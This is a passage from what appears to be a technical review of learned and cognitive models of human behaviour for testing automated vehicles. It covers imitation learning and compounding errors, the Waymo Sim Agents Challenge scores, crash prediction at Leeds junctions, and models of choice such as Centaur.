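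Merging needs much more. They suggest the modelled drivers would have to keep the same goals from moment to moment, signal what they are about to do, and make room when others signal. Timing also matters. In the earlier example of a car that merges 10 metres ahead, a half-second delay doubled the braking the other driver needed.

Their argument therefore holds for their own example, but it is easier to apply to car-following, where a few lines of arithmetic give the sensitivity. There is no such formula for merging, and finding out what matters requires already having a fairly good model of merging drivers. Markkula and Dogar accept that their list is only a hypothesis, and propose testing it by removing one feature at a time from simulated people and seeing whether the interaction still succeeds. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic may reproduce all the features, but Markkula and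 Dogar point out that the training doesn't show which ones the interaction depends on.

How much errors in the human model matter also depends on what the machine does. A car that merges behind another driver needs only a rough prediction of what that driver will do, whereas a car that merges in front needs an accurate prediction of how soon the driver will brake. Engineers who can't improve the model can still choose the manoeuvre that relies less on it.

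## Behaviour models learned from large datasets

A robot that treats people as approximately rational starts from a theory of how people choose. Engineers can instead use imitation learning, in which a neural network learns from recordings of real traffic what drivers, cyclists and pedestrians tend to do next.

### From recordings to a driver

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Each recorded moment supplies a situation s, such as the road layout and everyone's position and speed, and the action a that the driver took. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this average as small as possible:

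L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π_θ(s), a)

Here π_θ(s) is the network's action in situation s, ℓ measures how far that action is from the driver's, and the sum covers all N recorded moments.

A network can do very well by this measure and still drive off the road. Suppose it steers a simulated car at 50 km/h, ten times a second, and each time turns the car 0.1 degrees too far left. If every prediction starts from the recorded position, the car is never more than about 2 millimetres out of place. But if the network drives by itself, the errors add up, and after 8 seconds the car is pointing 8 degrees off course and is nearly 8 metres too far left.

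A network trained on recordings of human drivers may fail to steer back when the car drifts off course. Human drivers usually correct their steering before they drift far, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, use the term covariate shift for this mismatch between the situations in the recordings and those the network encounters. A small error takes the car into a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the network makes a larger error.

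Engineers distinguish two ways of testing a model. In open-loop evaluation, the model predicts the operator's actions from recorded situations, and its predictions don't affect what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, each of the model's actions changes the situation it must respond to next, so only this kind of test reveals errors that compound.

One remedy, called DAgger, lets the network drive, has an expert specify what to do in the situations that result, and adds the answers to the training data. This works, but it needs an expert repeatedly. A less demanding method keeps the network close to the recorded path as it drives, and trains it to return after each small departure.

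### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

Waymo, which developed the NIEON reference driver, also runs the main public competition for learned traffic. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules. Waymo's cars recorded the data, which consist of about 487,000 training scenes and 45,000 test scenes, each 9.1 seconds long. A competing model receives a map and the first 1.1 seconds of a scene, and must simulate all the road users present, up to 128, for the remaining 8 seconds. It must do this 32 times for each scene. The simulation must be closed-loop, meaning that the model receives the updated scene ten times a second.

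The score measures how probable the real future was according to the 32 simulated ones. If a real car didn't collide with anything, but its simulated counterpart collided in 2 of the 32 futures, the car scores about 30/32, or 0.94, for collisions. For speed, the scoring program makes a histogram of the simulated speeds and looks up how often the real speeds occur in it. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the weights in the 2025 version.

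| Group | Components | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning rate and its rate of change (5% each) | 20% |
| Interaction | Collisions (25%), distance to the nearest road user (10%), time to collision (10%) | 45% |
| Map | Leaving the road (25%), distance to the road edge (5%), running red lights (5%) | 35% |

Even a perfect simulator would score less than 1, because only one of several possible futures happened. In the 2023 version, a program that copied the real future scored 0.722. Waymo has changed the formula since then, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

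The first competition showed how much compounding errors matter. Waymo's researchers entered a network they had trained only to predict, and varied the interval between its predictions. It scored 0.575 when it made a new prediction every half second, but only 0.338 when it made one every tenth of a second, even though it was then using fresher information. At the shorter interval it built on its own output five times as often, and its score for staying on the road fell from 0.866 to 0.305.

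Most of the best recent entries resemble language models. They predict each road user's next short movement from a fixed vocabulary of movements, as a language model predicts the next word. Pei and colleagues took one of them, SMART, and trained it in three stages: on recordings, then in closed loop, then with the competition's own score as its reward. Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, instead added raw laser scans, which contain details that a list of positions omits, such as what is blocking a driver's view. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) gives the score of a very simple model for comparison.

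| Model | Score, 2025 version |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone keeps the same speed and direction | 0.3985 |
| SMART, trained on recordings | 0.7814 |
| SMART with closed-loop training | 0.7846 |
| SMART-R1, also rewarded for its score | 0.7858 |
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 |

The top models' scores differ very little. SMART-R1's gain is also hard to interpret, because training a model on the score will raise the score whether or not the traffic becomes more humanlike.

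### What a high score is worth in an emergency

Real emergencies have almost no effect on the score. If 5 of the 45,000 test scenes contained one, a model that got all five exactly right would gain at most 5/45,000, or about 0.0001, over a model that scored zero on them. AutoWorld's lead over the next best model in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' comparison is also 0.0001.

The simulated road users also collide much more often than real ones. SMART-R1 scores 0.971 for collisions. Roughly speaking, this means that a simulated road user hits something in up to 3% of its eight-second futures, or about once every four and a half minutes. (The competition counts any overlap between two outlines as a collision, however slight.)

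Some entrants in 2023 reduced collisions by searching for collision-free futures. Montali and colleagues point out that this excludes real behaviour, since distracted drivers do cause collisions, but they acknowledge that the dataset has few examples of such behaviour.

A better score doesn't guarantee fewer collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving with a model that learned mostly by driving among copies of itself. SMART scored higher (0.755 against 0.725) but collided more often and reached its destination less often. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) found a similar problem on simulated motorways, where three neural networks fitted to human driving crashed and left the road far more often than three older models built on simple rules.

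Simple rules also do better on realism than one might expect. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives a score of 0.653, under the 2024 formula, for a conventional traffic simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, compared with SMART's 7 million. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), the competition's score covers only selected road users in a scene, mostly those that the recording car could see for long enough.

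### Counting crashes at five junctions in Leeds

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) is the most direct test of traffic simulated by a learned model against real crashes. The researchers simulated five hours of morning rush-hour traffic at each of five junctions in Leeds, using a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. In police records, the junctions had between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes between vehicles a year.

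When the researchers simply counted the simulated crashes and scaled them up to a year, the results were absurd. They estimated no crashes at three junctions, 1,752 a year at another, and 47,304 a year at one that actually has 2.67.

The three zeros are not evidence against the network, though, because a perfect simulator would almost certainly have produced no crashes in five hours either. One crash in five hours scales up to 1,752 a year, so no simulation this short could have given the right annual figure. The figure of 47,304 is a real failure, because it means 27 simulated crashes in five hours, as many as the real junction has in about ten years.

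Liu and colleagues also tried an indirect method that uses near-misses. They recorded the shortest time to collision in each simulated conflict between two vehicles, fitted a curve to the most dangerous conflicts, and extended it to zero, which is a crash. The method applies extreme value theory, which hydrologists use similarly to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from ordinary ones.

| Method | Junctions where the prediction fell within the plausible range |
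| --- | --- |
| Simulated crashes from the network | 0 of 5 |
| Near-misses from the network, each hour analysed separately | 5 of 5 |
| Near-misses from the network, all hours combined | 3 of 5 |
| Near-misses from a rule-based model with standard settings | 0 of 5 |

Five out of five sounds impressive, but the plausible ranges are very wide. A junction with three crashes in three years could have a true rate anywhere from 0.21 to 2.92 a year. Someone who guessed 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have been right five times out of five. Still, the network's near-misses correctly identified the most dangerous junction, and they did so without any data on how people drive there. (Other researchers have had success with the rule-based model after fitting it to each junction, which is impossible for a junction that nobody has built yet.)

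These results probably arose because the recordings contain many near-misses but hardly any crashes. The network learned how people get into trouble and usually recover, but it had almost no examples of how they behave when they don't recover.

Adding crash data should help. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares real crashes with those from three scenario generators. Real drivers brake increasingly hard as the collision approaches. Two of the generators mostly had the other car speed up into the collision, so they would test an automated vehicle against drivers who behave like attackers. The third, CrashSim, which draws on real crash data, reproduced the braking. Its training makes this result partly expected, but the result does show that the fault lies in the data and can be fixed there.

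### Traffic around an unfamiliar machine

Developers want simulated traffic mainly to test new automated vehicles, so the simulated people have to react to a car that behaves unlike any in the recordings. Replaying the recordings doesn't work, because a recorded driver will drive straight into a test car that stops where the original car kept going.

The Waymo competition doesn't test this, because each entrant controls the automated car as well as the traffic around it. Montali and colleagues suggest that a future version could use a car that the entrants don't control.

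Pourkeshavarz and colleagues ran a test of this kind on another dataset. When the AutoWorld simulator controlled every vehicle, the collision rate was 8.1%. When an independent planner controlled the test car, the car collided with the simulated traffic in 10.5% of cases with a rule-based planner and 13.1% with a learned one. The corresponding rates for a rival simulator were 34.5% and 38.3%.

AutoWorld clearly performs better than the model it was compared with when the simulation includes a car it doesn't control. But the test shows only that the simulated drivers usually avoid the car, not that real drivers would react the same way, because nobody has recordings of people reacting to a car that has never been on the road.

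Drivers' reactions to another car probably depend on how that car behaves. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analyses how 50 people drove at the simulated junctions in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, where they met cars that always yielded, never yielded or responded to them. For each kind of car and each situation, it fits a separate equation that predicts the driver's acceleration from the last few seconds of both cars' movements.

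The equations differed markedly. At one junction, where the automated car went first, drivers braked as the yielding or responsive car came close. They accelerated when the car that never yielded approached, because it would soon be out of the way. A model trained only on encounters with yielding cars would have predicted braking. Some of the equations rest on only about eight encounters, and the researchers didn't test how well an equation for one kind of car predicts reactions to another. That test would be useful and easy to do with the data they already have.

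### Putting some theory back

If recordings can't supply examples of crashes, a model might instead rely on a theory of how drivers see and decide. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a simulated driver this way, without training it on a large dataset. It predicts several things that the other car might do next, at first giving more weight to those that obey the traffic rules. Like the evidence-accumulation models of braking, it responds when the evidence reaches a threshold, but here the evidence is surprise, a measure of how unexpected events are. It then compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best.

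The researchers adjusted the parameters by hand to match two situations, one in which a car ahead brakes and one in which an oncoming car crosses the centre line. They then tried the same parameters on a third, in which a car turns right at a red light into the driver's path. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator.

The model also crashes where people do. In one version of the oncoming-car situation, it's hard to tell which way the other car will go, and most human participants hit it. The model hit it in 82% of runs, or 52% when the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans. When they removed the gradual build-up of surprise, the model reacted so quickly at the junction that it avoided every collision there, including those that people couldn't avoid.

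This is better evidence of generalisation than any of the learned models offers for emergencies. However, the researchers specified which traffic rule mattered in each case, so the situations weren't quite untouched. The model has also only been used with one other car, which never reacted to it. A network trained on Waymo's data handles a junction with dozens of road users, but nobody has shown that it hesitates or crashes for the same reasons as people.

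A hybrid of a learned model and a cognitive model could in principle have the strengths of both. One competition entry, comBOT, combines the output of SMART with that of a cognitive driver model. It scored 0.7837, slightly below the 0.7846 that Pei and colleagues list for SMART with closed-loop training, so the cognitive model did not improve performance in ordinary traffic. It might still help in emergencies, where a theory of the driver is most useful, but the competition's score can't show this.

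Designers can also use a learned model for some decisions and a conventional formula for others. In Broaddus and colleagues' experiment, the responsive car used a network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide when to cross the junction. A conventional car-following formula then controlled its speed. An engineer can check the formula on paper, and the network's mistakes are limited to crossing at the wrong moment.

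### A model of human choices in general

All these models are about traffic. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) try to predict human behaviour in almost any psychology experiment. They further trained an existing large language model on written transcripts of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a transcript of the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far.

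Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than existing cognitive models did. Psychologists had designed most of those models for a particular task. Centaur also predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task, changed the task's structure, or used a kind of task it hadn't been trained on.

Centaur's predictions are better, but still far from certain. In the two-step task, people repeatedly choose between options whose chances of a reward slowly change. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which criticises interpretations of Centaur's results, reports an average error of 0.51 on a logarithmic scale for this task. This means Centaur gave the choices people actually made a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. However, when Centaur played the task by itself, it reproduced the mixture of strategies found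 among people, some of whom plan ahead while others just repeat choices that were rewarded.

For an engineer, the most worrying criticism of Centaur is that it seems to get much of its accuracy from patterns in participants' earlier choices, and less than one would hope from understanding the task. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University removed the instructions from some of the transcripts, or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur still often predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised cognitive models did, even though a person given different instructions would have behaved differently.

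The best answer to this is Binz and colleagues' own tests on new tasks, which a model that had only memorised the old tasks should fail. But a new task can contain familiar patterns. For example, people tend to repeat rewarded choices in almost any experiment, and a model can predict their choices from that tendency without using the instructions, so both findings can be true.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects on principle that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. Centaur would probably fit any sufficiently regular data, including data that didn't come from people. Without a mechanism, it is hard to say in advance where its predictions will fail, which matters even to an engineer who only needs the predictions to be right.

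### From choices to control

Laboratory choices can help an engineer understand decisions that a person makes one at a time, such as whether to accept a robot's advice, which of two checklists to start with, or whether to switch on the automation. A model like Centaur might help a designer compare two displays before testing either on people.

It gives the engineer little information about control, where timing and force matter as much as the choice itself. In the earlier example of the crossover model, an extra 0.2 seconds of delay brought a stable pilot and aircraft to the verge of oscillating. The pilot makes the same choices with or without the delay, so a transcript of those choices would be identical.

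The first officer of Flight 587 and the crews of the 737 MAX also acted amid violent motion or several alarms at once, conditions that no laboratory transcript contains. In an experiment, a participant who loses a few points can take as long as they like over the next choice.

Some researchers use language models directly as drivers, by describing the traffic in words and asking what to do. According to Rahmani and colleagues, these models have some common sense about unusual situations, follow instructions and can explain their decisions in words, but they are slow, sometimes produce false information and handle physical space poorly. They consider the models impractical for simulating many road users at once. Simulating a full scene in the Waymo competition requires 80 decisions for each of 128 road users in each of 32 futures, or about 328,000 decisions. At a tenth of a second per decision,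 one after another, that would take about nine hours.

Speed will matter less as computers improve, and a simulator can always pause while the model computes its response. But the time the model takes is unrelated to the time a person would take. To simulate a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice that the automation has failed, the engineer has to add that delay manually, based on measurements of people.

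An engineer can tell a language model that it is a tired commuter who has trusted the car for six months, and it will probably give a plausible account of what such a person would do. But the experiments on Centaur show that a model can predict people well even when its instructions have little effect on its predictions. Before relying on the simulated commuter, the engineer would have to check that changing the description changes the model's behaviour as much as fatigue and habit change a real driver's. This check requires the data on tired drivers who trust their cars that the simulation was meant to replace.
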